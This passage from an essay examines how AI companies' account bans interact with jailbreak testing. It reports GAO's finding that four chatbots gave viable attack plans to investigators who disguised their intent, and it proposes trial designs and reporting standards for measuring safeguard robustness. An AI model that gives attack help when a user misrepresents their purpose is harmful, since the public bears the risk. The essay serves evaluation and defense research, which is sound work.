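| Parts of the chat history disappeared the day after the test | 2 |

GAO couldn't tell whether safeguards or errors had caused the chats to go missing. Either way, deleting a conversation a day later does little to stop an attacker who has already copied what he needs. It may do more harm to a researcher who didn't save a copy, because she loses the evidence for her finding.

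Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of IT and cybersecurity, described one company's breakdown of more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). About a third had led to harmless answers, a third to refusals and a third to redirections toward something less harmful. The model thus refused roughly 100 times, yet the account stayed open until GAO had finished. Cunningham and colleagues counted a bounty participant as an attacker once 5% of the participant's queries were blocked. The refusal rate here was far higher, although a refusal by the model isn't quite the same as a block by a filter.

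Brinsa argues that such safeguards judge a user's intent from context the user writes, so a patient liar can get through one layer after another. I think that is right about single answers.

 Account enforcement could in principle do better, because no cover story removes a hundred refusals from an account's history.

Innocent users get refusals too. Suppose one user in a million is planning an attack, and one innocent user in a thousand gets 20 refusals in a week because he writes thrillers or is curious what the model will do. A rule that closed every account at 20 refusals in a week would ban about a thousand innocent users for each attacker. Companies can avoid this by reviewing accounts before suspending them, but a review takes time, and GAO needed less than 12 hours.

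The tests don't prove that enforcement is always this slow. GAO stopped as soon as it had what it wanted, so a suspension that would have come in the fifteenth hour counts as too late. Four accounts are also a small sample. If companies stopped half of all such projects in time, there would still be a 1 in 16 chance that all four got through.

### Three poor answers out of 325

OpenAI told GAO that it had reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses from the test and found that three (0.9%) fell short of its current policy, Brinsa reports. That figure seems to contradict the test's result. Walsh concluded that "those safeguards didn't work".

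Both can be right, because OpenAI counted responses and GAO counted projects. If each response has an independent 0.9% chance of falling short, a project with 325 responses has about a 95% chance of containing at least one failure. If OpenAI cut the rate to 0.09%, about a quarter of projects that long would still contain one.

The failure rate per response also falls when an attacker needs more prompts to get the same number of bad answers. An attacker who gets three bad answers from 50 prompts produces a rate of 6%, while one who needs 325 prompts produces 0.9%. The lower rate does reflect a system that is harder to break, but both attackers get the same three answers.

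Some of the useful information may have come from outside those three responses. Some of the answers OpenAI passed may have looked harmless individually but helped in combination, as in the split-up jobs that Brown and colleagues describe. OpenAI's rule is meant to cover such cases by requiring models to refuse when the context points to illicit intent, even if the same information would be fine elsewhere. To apply that rule fully, a grader would have to read each answer in light of the whole conversation.

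OpenAI and GAO also asked different questions. OpenAI assessed its own model, checking whether it had followed company policy. GAO asked whether the results would help someone carry out an attack. GAO has kept the prompts and detailed answers out of its report for good reason, so outsiders can't check either judgement.

### What the companies replied

*GAO's Chatbots Produced Attack Plans* (The Stochastic Parrot, 2026), an automated comparison of 11 outlets' coverage, lists the limits GAO states. GAO tested each platform once, its sample was not statistically significant, and the details it obtained were not novel.

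One success is weak evidence of how often a single platform lets such projects succeed. We would expect it if the platform let nearly all of them succeed, but it would hardly be surprising if the platform let only a third succeed. Four successes in four tests are stronger evidence about the group. If each platform let such projects succeed only a quarter of the time, the chance of four successes would be 1 in 256.

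All four companies said they had improved their products since the tests, and Google pointed out that GAO had used earlier models. This is a fair objection to citing the study as evidence about current models. Claude Fable 5 came out in June and GPT-6 Astra in September, so GAO can't have tested either. The tests were about seven months old when the results became public.

The choice of scenarios may matter as much as the age of the models. The filters that OpenAI and Anthropic describe in most detail cover other dangers, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, so their models may be less protected against requests about bombs and attacks on substations. GAO's result is therefore compatible with the AI Security Institute's finding that universal jailbreaks for biological misuse had become much harder to find.

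Anthropic conceded that a determined tester can sometimes get harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request. Mascaro reported that the company took the finding seriously but said it couldn't verify it. OpenAI, by contrast, had enough information to review 325 responses. Anthropic also disputed the comparison between models, according to FedScoop. The objection is reasonable because each platform faced only one of the two scenarios, but GAO hid the names, so readers can't rank the companies anyway.

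The reply from SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) bears most directly on enforcement. GAO's results came from paid accounts in the United States, and the company said it "provides unique moderation policies for registered, paid US account holders". Brinsa, citing FedScoop, notes that SpaceXAI treats these accounts as lower risk than free or foreign ones.

This makes some sense, because paying customers are easier to identify. But GAO's investigators paid under invented identities, and a criminal could try the same. Differences in moderation also mean that "ordinary account" can describe several test conditions. A researcher who attacks Grok from a free account in Europe may face stricter moderation than GAO did, and she could report a lower attack success rate for the same model. Anyone who publishes a rate from ordinary accounts should say which plan and country they used.

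### Accounts closed over real misuse

GAO's investigators never intended to carry out an attack. Records of real misuse are messier, but they show what companies did about people who might have carried one out.

In 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had banned accounts over queries about poisons and biological weapons, and that some of those queries had received detailed answers. In those cases, as in GAO's tests, the ban came after the answer, so it didn't keep the user from getting the information. This doesn't establish that anyone came closer to making a weapon, because a detailed answer isn't necessarily a useful one.

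In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had cut off several users whose work looked close to bioweapons research. According to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, which relays a New York Times report, the users had got around Anthropic's geographic restrictions and hidden the purpose of their work. One reportedly wanted help with a grant proposal for genetically modifying a virus, which can be legitimate science. Anthropic couldn't establish whether any of them meant harm, but it closed the accounts because they combined sensitive research with concealment.

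Claude had probably already given these users some help by the time Anthropic banned them, but any attack was probably still far off, because someone still writing a grant proposal is usually a long way from finished laboratory work. If the users meant harm, the bans could have deprived them of months of assistance. If they didn't, the bans prevented no attack and some scientists lost a useful tool. Nobody can count these cases as prevented attacks without knowing what the users intended.

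A jailbreak test would also miss whatever protection these bans gave, because Anthropic acted partly on where the users were and how they had hidden their location, and an attack success rate measures neither. But the same signals could also flag an independent tester. To learn how Claude treats ordinary customers, a tester has to hide the purpose of her requests, as GAO did, and a monitoring system may treat that as a reason to close her account.

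In one case OpenAI recorded, neither a refusal nor a ban prevented the harm. OpenAI's February 2026 report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes a user who asked for a plan for a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. The model refused. The user returned weeks later with prompts indicating that the operation had gone ahead, CyberScoop reported. He asked ChatGPT to edit status reports, which suggested that Chinese law enforcement had run the campaign without OpenAI's model. OpenAI banned him after discovering the activity, according to CNN.

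So the account was still open weeks after a request that the model had recognised as unacceptable. An earlier ban would have made little difference to the campaign, because the people behind it had other tools, including AI models they ran themselves. OpenAI would also have lost a valuable source, since it learned from the user's own reports about an effort with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. I have seen no sign that OpenAI left the account open on purpose, but a company could reasonably do so when watching a user is more useful than stopping them.

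Published cases are a poor guide to how often bans come in time. If a company closes an account after the second suspicious question, there is nothing to report, and the case is counted only in a total such as Anthropic's 11.4 million bans. Attackers whom no company notices don't appear either. Newspapers tend to cover cases in which a user got far enough to be alarming before the company caught him. Authorities say that some attackers got further and that gunmen used AI to plan mass shootings in Florida and Canada, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). By contrast, Anthropic reported that users in Yemen had tried to build missiles with its model and failed.

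### How much a late ban prevents

Whether a ban comes too late depends on how much help the attacker still needs. Suppose a company closes each account two days after its first alarming request. An attacker who needs only 12 hours of help will finish before the ban. The novice in the earlier safety-case example, who needs 100 answers and gets five a day, will have only ten and will need nine more accounts. If each takes three days to replace, the bans add 27 days to a 20-day project.

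GAO's tests are evidence about the first kind of project. All four investigations of the spring 2026 models finished before any company closed an account, so enforcement did not protect the public from those projects or keep GAO from finding the failures. An attacker developing a biological weapon probably needs help for months, so a ban that comes after several answers could still prevent most of the harm. Anthropic's biology cases are consistent with this, but they can't confirm it because the users' intent is unknown.

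Late bans may also affect researchers more than quick attackers. If a company closes every account the day after its first successful jailbreak, an attacker with one short project still has time to complete it. A researcher who had planned ten studies on the same account, and who obeys the rule against opening another, completes and publishes only one. The bans therefore prevent nine studies, but they prevent an attack only if the attacker had planned a second one.

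## How an evaluator can separate robustness from deterrence

Anthropic defended Claude Fable's safeguards by pointing out that nobody had sent the company a concerning jailbreak that led to a harmful result. That could mean that Fable is very hard to break, or that bans and the fear of them kept failures from reaching Anthropic. Waiting for more reports won't settle this, because anything that kept people from reporting before will probably still do so.

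Comparing existing tests won't settle it either. Contractors whose accounts were safe never got a working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, while GAO got viable attack plans from all four platforms through ordinary accounts. The testers who risked a ban had more success, but the models, the tasks and the standard of success were also different. An evaluator needs to hold those constant and change only the enforcement.

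### The same tasks on three kinds of account

Suppose an evaluator writes 400 forbidden tasks, hires 60 testers, and randomly divides them into three groups of 20. Each group covers the whole list, with each tester attempting 20 tasks in random order. Everyone attacks the same version of the model, with the same filters and the same time limit per task.

Testers in the exempt group use accounts that the developer has agreed not to suspend or restrict. Testers in the ordinary group use accounts like any customer's and have to stop if they are banned. Testers in the replacement group also start with ordinary accounts, but the developer gives them a new one after each ban so they can continue. The results below are invented.

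| Group | Tasks | Successes | Success rate per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt accounts | 400 | 48 | 12% |
| Ordinary accounts | 400 | 12 | 3% |
| Ordinary accounts, replaced after each ban | 400 | 40 | 10% |

If a ban stops a tester from reaching a task, the task counts as unsuccessful. Leaving such tasks out would remove the effect the evaluator wants to measure.

Enforcement lowers the success rate by 9 percentage points, from 12% to 3%. The standard error of a difference between two rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, each measured on *n* tasks, is

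*√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]*

The standard error here is about 1.8 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from about 5.4 to 12.6 points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

Replacing the accounts brings back 7 of the 9 points. The other 2 points are protection that lasts even against someone who can get new accounts free. A ban might provide this protection because the user loses a conversation that took 40 messages to build up, or because the company recognises that the new account belongs to the same person.

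A researcher who obeys the rule against opening a second account is like the ordinary group, while a criminal with a supply of stolen accounts is closer to the replacement group. If outsiders published only results from ordinary accounts, readers would see a success rate of 3%, when such a criminal could expect 10%.

The 7 points have some value, since many attackers can't easily get another account. To find out how many can't, the evaluator would need a separate estimate of what a replacement account costs, like the one in Clymer and colleagues' safety case.

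If all three groups instead succeeded on about 3% of tasks, the model and its filters would be providing nearly all the protection. If the exempt group succeeded on 12% and the other two on 3%, the bans would be stopping well-supplied attackers as well as researchers, and the company would have good reason to count the bans as a defence.

The evaluator should also calculate the success rate for only the tasks that testers reached. Suppose bans came early and the ordinary group reached only 110 of its 400 tasks. Its 12 successes would be 10.9% of the tasks it reached, close to the exempt group's 12%, so the bans would have cut testing short without making the model much harder to break. If the group had reached 380 tasks and still succeeded on only 12, lost time couldn't explain the gap between the groups. The testers might have grown cautious, or the company might have moved their accounts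 to a stricter version of the model.

A trial of this size provides little evidence about lasting protection. The interval for those 2 points runs from about −2.3 to 6.3, which includes no protection. The evaluator would need about 3,800 tasks per group for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2 points.

Even the interval for the 9 points is too narrow, because it treats every task as independent. A tester who finds a universal jailbreak on her third task can use it on all the rest. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the variance by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of tasks per tester and *ρ* measures how correlated one tester's results are. With 20 tasks per tester and a *ρ* of 0.1, the variance nearly triples and the interval widens to about 2.9 to 15.1 points. Hiring more testers would therefore narrow the interval more than writing more tasks.

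### Keeping the groups comparable

The exempt accounts have to keep every filter that ordinary customers get. If the company switched off other safeguards along with enforcement, as OpenAI did for the UK's AI Security Institute, the evaluator would wrongly attribute the filters' effect to bans.

Outsiders often can't tell what blocked an answer. Longpre and colleagues note that it may be a filter on the user's input, the model's own refusal or the interface. The company's logs should show which it was, and they would also show when the company moved an account to a stricter model without telling the user.

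Testers should use the same kinds of wording in every group and not tell the model about the trial. *Saying “for AI safety research” made models refuse more* reports an informal experiment in which adding that phrase to 100 harmless paraphrasing requests led some leading models of the time to refuse more often. If only the exempt testers felt free to mention research, they might get more refusals for reasons unrelated to their accounts.

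The groups also have to work at the same time. If the developer patches known jailbreaks every 24 hours, as in Clymer and colleagues' safety case, a jailbreak the exempt group found on Monday might no longer work for the ordinary group on Wednesday. The developer could delay its fixes until the trial ended, but for a dangerous jailbreak it would be better to fix all three groups' systems at once and record the time.

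Staff who review suspicious accounts shouldn't know which ones belong to the trial, or they may treat those accounts differently. A few people elsewhere in the company need a list of the trial accounts so that they can supply new ones and stop the trial if something goes wrong.

It's less clear what to tell the testers. If they know they can lose their accounts, the trial measures the effect of their caution as well as the effect of the bans; otherwise it measures only the effect of the bans. An evaluator who wants both measurements could tell a random half of each group.

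Exempt testers may also get careless, since being detected has no consequences for them. Clymer and colleagues' design includes a time penalty for notional bans, which would keep testers discreet. That suits a developer who wants to imitate a careful attacker, but an evaluator who wants to learn what people find when they needn't worry about enforcement should leave the penalty out.

Clymer and colleagues would pay contractors a flat wage plus a bonus for getting past the safeguards, and would not let them hold shares in the developer. A tester who owned shares could hold back to make a model look robust. The same terms would make sense for all three groups here.

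### People who never start testing

Even if it is run well, this trial measures only how bans affect people who are already testing, because everyone in it has agreed to attack the model and is being paid. If fear of a ban had kept away 80 of 100 would-be testers, the evaluator would recruit from the other 20 and could get the same three success rates.

To find people who avoid testing because they fear suspension, someone has to change that threat and count who starts testing. Suppose a company takes a list of 2,000 security researchers, most of whom have never tested an AI model. It writes to all of them about how to report failures, and in a random half of the letters it also promises not to suspend accounts for good-faith tests. Over six months, 40 of the 1,000 people who received the promise start testing, compared with 20 of the 1,000 who didn't. The difference is 2 percentage points,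 with a 95% interval of about 0.5 to 3.5. Because everyone got a letter, contact from the company alone can't explain the difference.

Twice as many testers wouldn't necessarily find twice as many failures, so the company would have to follow both groups and count what they found. It might need a much longer list, because most people on it would never find anything. Researchers also talk to each other, so someone without the promise might hear about it and assume it covered her too, which would make the effect look smaller than it is.

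If a company wanted to eventually protect everyone, it could introduce a safe harbor in stages. It might enrol 40 university laboratories and extend the safe harbor to ten of them each quarter, in random order. In the second quarter, the evaluator would compare the 20 laboratories with it to the 20 still waiting. Both groups would face the same new models and read the same news, so neither the models nor the news could explain a difference between the groups.

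The main problem with this design is that laboratories may hold back reports until the promise covers them. Suppose the promise has no effect on how much they test in the long run, and each would normally report two failures a quarter. If each laboratory saves one report from the quarter before it is covered for the quarter after, then in the same quarter those about to be covered report one failure each and the newly covered ones report three. The safe harbor then appears to triple reporting, although it has only delayed some reports by a quarter. An evaluator can check for this by following each laboratory for several quarters after it gets the promise.

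Laboratories may also share jailbreaks, which would hide part of the effect. If the promise comes with free credits or a helpful contact at the company, those could raise the number of reports even if nobody had feared a ban.

Companies are already adopting legal protections at different times, which might allow a cheaper study. HackerOne has offered a ready-made safe harbor for AI research since January 2026. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods) analysed the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and how they changed over time, so similar work could supply the dates. But companies choose when to adopt a policy. One might do so just after hiring a team to handle reports, or just before launching a product with many new flaws, and either could also affect the number of reports. HackerOne's safe harbor also concerns lawsuits, so studying it would show little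 about the fear of losing an account.

### Counting reports before and after a policy change

If a company changes its rules for everyone on the same day, an evaluator can use another company as the comparison group. Suppose Company A promises not to ban researchers, and its reported failures rise from 10 in the quarter before the promise to 25 in the quarter after. Over the same period, reports at Company B, which changed nothing, rise from 10 to 15. If A's reports would have risen by the same number as B's without the promise, then the promise accounts for 10 of A's 15 extra reports.

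This apparently large effect could be due to chance because the counts are small. If each count follows a Poisson distribution, as counts of independent events do, its variance is about equal to the count. The four counts add up to 60, so the standard error of the estimated effect is √60, or 7.7, and the 95% interval runs from about −5 to 25 reports. The evaluator would need more companies or a longer period for a more precise estimate.

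The comparison also fails if something else happened to only one company. Company A might have released a new model that quarter, raised its rewards or opened an easier reporting form. Testers might also have moved from B to A, which would raise A's total and lower B's, counting the move twice in the comparison.

Google has made a similar change, but to rewards rather than account protection. In July 2024 it raised the top reward in its main bug bounty programme from $31,337 to $101,010. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) compared that programme with two others at Google whose rewards hadn't changed. The data covered 2023 and 2024 and included 957 bugs from the main programme and 367 from the other two.

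Total reports in the programme rose by about 13 a month, or 37%, but Wang and colleagues couldn't rule out chance when they tested for a jump at the time of the change. The evidence was stronger for bugs in the most sensitive products, where the top reward had risen most. Reports of these bugs rose by three a month, and the other programmes had no similar increase.

The number of new researchers joining each month hardly changed, but the higher rewards brought in a small group of unusually productive newcomers and led experienced participants to look for more serious bugs. If bans have the opposite effect, a company could lose most of its serious findings while the number of testers stayed about the same, and an evaluator who counted only testers would miss the loss.

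The study had advantages that would be hard to repeat now. Few researchers worked in both sets of programmes, so people moving between them can't explain much. Wang and colleagues also ended their main analysis in December 2024, partly because AI tools for finding bugs became popular the next year. A rise in reports after a policy change in 2026 might come from better tools instead of the policy.

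Anthropic made a change in mid-2026 that looks suitable for this kind of study. It opened a programme on HackerOne where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. According to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026), anyone can take part without a non-disclosure agreement and can publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic's programme for jailbreaks on biological, chemical and nuclear weapons remains closed. An evaluator could compare cyber reports with weapons reports on the same model, before and after the change.

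The timing makes most of this comparison unreliable. Quartz (2026) reported the planned programme along with Fable 5's return from its shutdown, when Anthropic also added a new cyber classifier. Fable 5 had been available for only a few days before the shutdown, so there are few earlier reports to compare with. Outsiders can't see the weapons reports, and news coverage had drawn particular attention to cyber jailbreaks. The programme also made jailbreaks easier to report but didn't clearly protect the accounts of people who look for them, so a rise in reports wouldn't show that people had been afraid of bans.

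### Estimating failures that nobody found

An evaluator can also estimate how many failures are still missing from the record. Suppose two teams test the same model separately. One finds 30 distinct failures and the other finds 20, with 6 in common. The second team found 6 of the first team's 30, or a fifth. If it also found a fifth of all the failures there are, its 20 finds imply a total of 100. In general,

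*estimated total = (found by team 1 × found by team 2) / found by both*

The teams know of 30 + 20 − 6 = 44 failures, so the estimate implies that 56 more are undiscovered. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many of them appear in a second catch.

With only six failures in common, the estimate is very rough. Chapman's version of the formula, which corrects for small numbers, adds one to each of the three counts and subtracts one from the result. It gives 92 failures, with a 95% interval of about 46 to 138, so the model might have almost no undiscovered failures or more than 90.

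Fear of bans can make the estimate much too low. Suppose the model has another 60 failures on biological weapons, and both teams avoid the subject because they don't want to lose their accounts. Those failures appear on neither list, so the estimate remains 100 when the real total is 160.

Partial avoidance has a similar effect. Suppose there are 50 failures on safe topics and 50 on risky topics, and each team has a 50% chance of finding each safe-topic failure but only a 10% chance of finding each risky-topic one. On average, each team finds 30 failures, 13 of which the other team also finds. The formula then estimates a total of about 69 instead of the true 100. It gives a lower total when the overlap is larger, and here the overlap is large because both teams looked mostly in the same places, not because they found most of the failures.

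*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026), a study of a different counting problem, shows how easily such an error goes unnoticed. It used the overlap between several incomplete logs to estimate how many actions an AI agent had taken. In one test, a live system lost records when components failed. Theodoro excluded 23 runs with faulty data, and the 95% interval contained the true number in 269 of the remaining 277. But in a simulation where one kind of action was a fifth more likely to go unrecorded, the interval contained the true number 19% of the time. The interval was barely wider than before, so a reader could not have detected the error from the result.

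When testers avoid a topic, their results have a gap, like logs that miss one kind of action. Theodoro concludes that people have to examine how the logs were made to check whether the method will work, because they can't detect the problem from the estimate itself. An evaluator should likewise ask both teams which topics they avoided before she looks at the overlap.

*Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes more elaborate models that account for differences in how hard bugs are to find and how skilled testers are. These models can correct for failures that testers rarely find, but not for a topic that nobody tests.

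The estimate can also be too high. If one team tests only biology and the other only cybersecurity, their findings will have almost no overlap, however thorough the teams are. The evaluator also has to decide when two jailbreaks are the same. If she fails to notice that three of the six shared failures match, the estimate doubles to 200. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) recounts that software engineers have had the same difficulty with defects since Eick and colleagues first applied the method to software reviews. Eick and colleagues couldn't check their estimates either, because they didn't know the true number of defects.

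The best remedy is to assign topics to both teams instead of letting them choose, give both teams accounts exempt from enforcement, and make a separate estimate for each topic. If the teams' findings on a topic don't overlap, the evaluator should report that she can't estimate it.

A developer that cares less about the total can estimate the chance that the next test session will reveal a new kind of failure. The simplest method, the Good-Turing estimate, divides the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once by the number of sessions. If eight kinds were each seen once in 1,000 sessions, the chance is about 0.8%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper limit on this chance that remains valid even if the developer checks it after every session and stops testing as soon as it is low enough.

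Their basic method assumes that the test sessions are a random sample of how people will use the system. They extend it to cases where the sample differs from real use in a known way, but no adjustment can account for a topic that testers never tried. Jailbreakers also choose the requests most likely to make the model fail, so a low chance of surprise in everyday use is weak evidence of what they will find.

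### Permission, law and dangerous answers

The three-group trial needs the company's agreement, because only the company can exempt accounts and replace banned ones. Before any results are known, the evaluator and the company should sign a contract that specifies the accounts, the models, the dates and who may publish the results. Otherwise the company could suppress an embarrassing result.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest reasonable publication terms, under which companies could keep harmful answers and full prompts secret, but researchers could describe their findings in general terms once the company has fixed the problem or a set period has passed. Researchers could also report the weakness to governments and to other companies whose models share it. In a trial of enforcement, these terms would let the evaluator publish every success rate.

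An evaluator without the company's agreement could still test from ordinary accounts, as GAO did at a senator's request. Stanford HAI, a university institute that studies AI, has pointed out that a university group that did the same would break the companies' rules, even if it only wanted to assess threats to national security. The US Justice Department's policy on good-faith security research covers only criminal charges, so it wouldn't protect the group's accounts.

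Testers also have to agree to the risks. OpenAI may close a banned person's other accounts, so testers in the ordinary group should not use their own names, cards or personal accounts unless the company has promised to undo any damage. The company also has to supply or approve any invented identities. Some companies may report serious cases to the police, as the hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' safety case does. The people who hold the list of trial accounts need to be able to stop such a report before the police act on it.

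The work can also be distressing. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) describes risks to the mental health of people who spend their days getting AI models to produce harmful material. It recommends more secure jobs and exercises that help testers step out of the attacker's role after each session. Testers should be able to refuse a topic without losing pay, but the evaluator has to record the refusal. Otherwise, it will look as if the model is safe on a topic that the tester avoided.

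How to handle dangerous answers depends on the subject. For prompt injection, testers can use dummy inboxes and web pages that no real customer visits. For biological weapons, the evaluator can use harmless stand-ins for the real questions and have a few vetted specialists grade the answers on the company's own computers. The evaluator can then measure a success rate without anyone having to build a weapon.

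Reviewers may later dispute whether an answer was harmful, so the evaluator shouldn't delete everything immediately. She can destroy the dangerous text after two specialists have graded it independently, and keep the scores, times and account records. She shouldn't rely on the company to keep the records. Anthropic said it required 30-day retention of Fable customers' data to investigate jailbreaks, and a trial could easily last longer than that.

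### Designs that evaluators have and haven't tried

Nobody seems to have published a trial that randomly varied the risk of losing an AI account. The closest studies each cover part of the problem.

| Design | Closest work | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt, ordinary and replaced accounts | Clymer and colleagues propose exempt red-teamers and a separate test of ban evasion; GAO used ordinary accounts | A real trial with the same tasks in every group |
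| Safe harbor introduced in stages | HackerOne offers a legal promise that organisations can adopt | Random order, and protection from bans |
| Reports before and after a policy change | Wang and colleagues studied higher rewards at Google | A change in the risk of a ban |
| Overlap between two teams | Theodoro counted unrecorded actions by AI agents | Two jailbreak teams with assigned topics |

The overlap estimate would be the easiest to try. Companies already hire several firms to attack the same model, as OpenAI did with four for GPT-6 Astra, and could ask them to compare the jailbreaks they find. But those four firms found no jailbreaks that met the severity criteria, so there would be no overlap to measure. The method would work better on less severe failures.

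The three-group trial is also feasible. OpenAI and Anthropic already give contractors special access, and 60 testers is far fewer than either company has recruited for some earlier tests. The main obstacle may be that a company has little to gain. If the trial showed that bans hid many failures, the company would look bad. If it showed that bans worked, attackers would learn roughly how much enforcement they had to get around. A government institute could run the trial at several companies at once and publish the results without naming the companies. This would reduce the embarrassment but make the results less useful to customers.

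### What to publish with a success rate

Even without a new trial, testers could make their results much easier to interpret by publishing a few more facts. The example below describes the ordinary group in the invented trial.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Account type | 20 ordinary paid accounts in the United States |
| Attempts | 1,650 attempts on 110 tasks, out of 400 assigned |
| Bans met | 16 accounts closed |
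| Tests abandoned | 270 tasks because of bans, 20 because one tester withdrew |
| Topics avoided | Biology, except for harmless stand-ins |
| Layers switched on | Refusal training, system prompt, filters and account monitoring |
| Findings withheld | Details of 2 of the 12 successes until the company fixes them |

From these facts, a reader can calculate three success rates: 0.7% per attempt, 10.9% per task reached and 3% per task assigned. The last two differ because bans and one withdrawal prevented most of the testing. If the testers had published only the 3% rate, a reader might have attributed it to the model's robustness.

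"Bans met" should include warnings, slower service and any known move to a stricter model, since these can change later answers without closing the account. Testers who know only that a request failed should say so and not guess which layer stopped it. They should also give their reason for avoiding each topic, because leaving one out for safety has different implications from leaving it out for fear of a ban.

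Testers who didn't record their hours can still estimate them. For the bounty described in *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic divided its logs into short periods, counted those in which someone was active, and used a survey of participants to work out how much time each period represented. Anthropic noted that participants may have overstated their hours in the survey.

The AI Security Institute offers a template for describing safeguard tests, alongside its *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*. Companies could add the enforcement entries to a template like this one. They should also say who decided what counted as a success, because Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that companies grade jailbreaks of their own models, often by unpublished rules.

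Companies would have to supply some of the facts about withheld findings. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper e-mailed xAI, now SpaceXAI, a universal jailbreak with evidence that it produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply. He and Gleave want an independent body to receive such reports and publish how many jailbreaks each model has, how serious they are and how long the company takes to fix them. Until that body exists, a company that publishes a low attack success rate could at least state how many reports it received from outsiders, how many it rejected or never answered, and how many it has kept secret.
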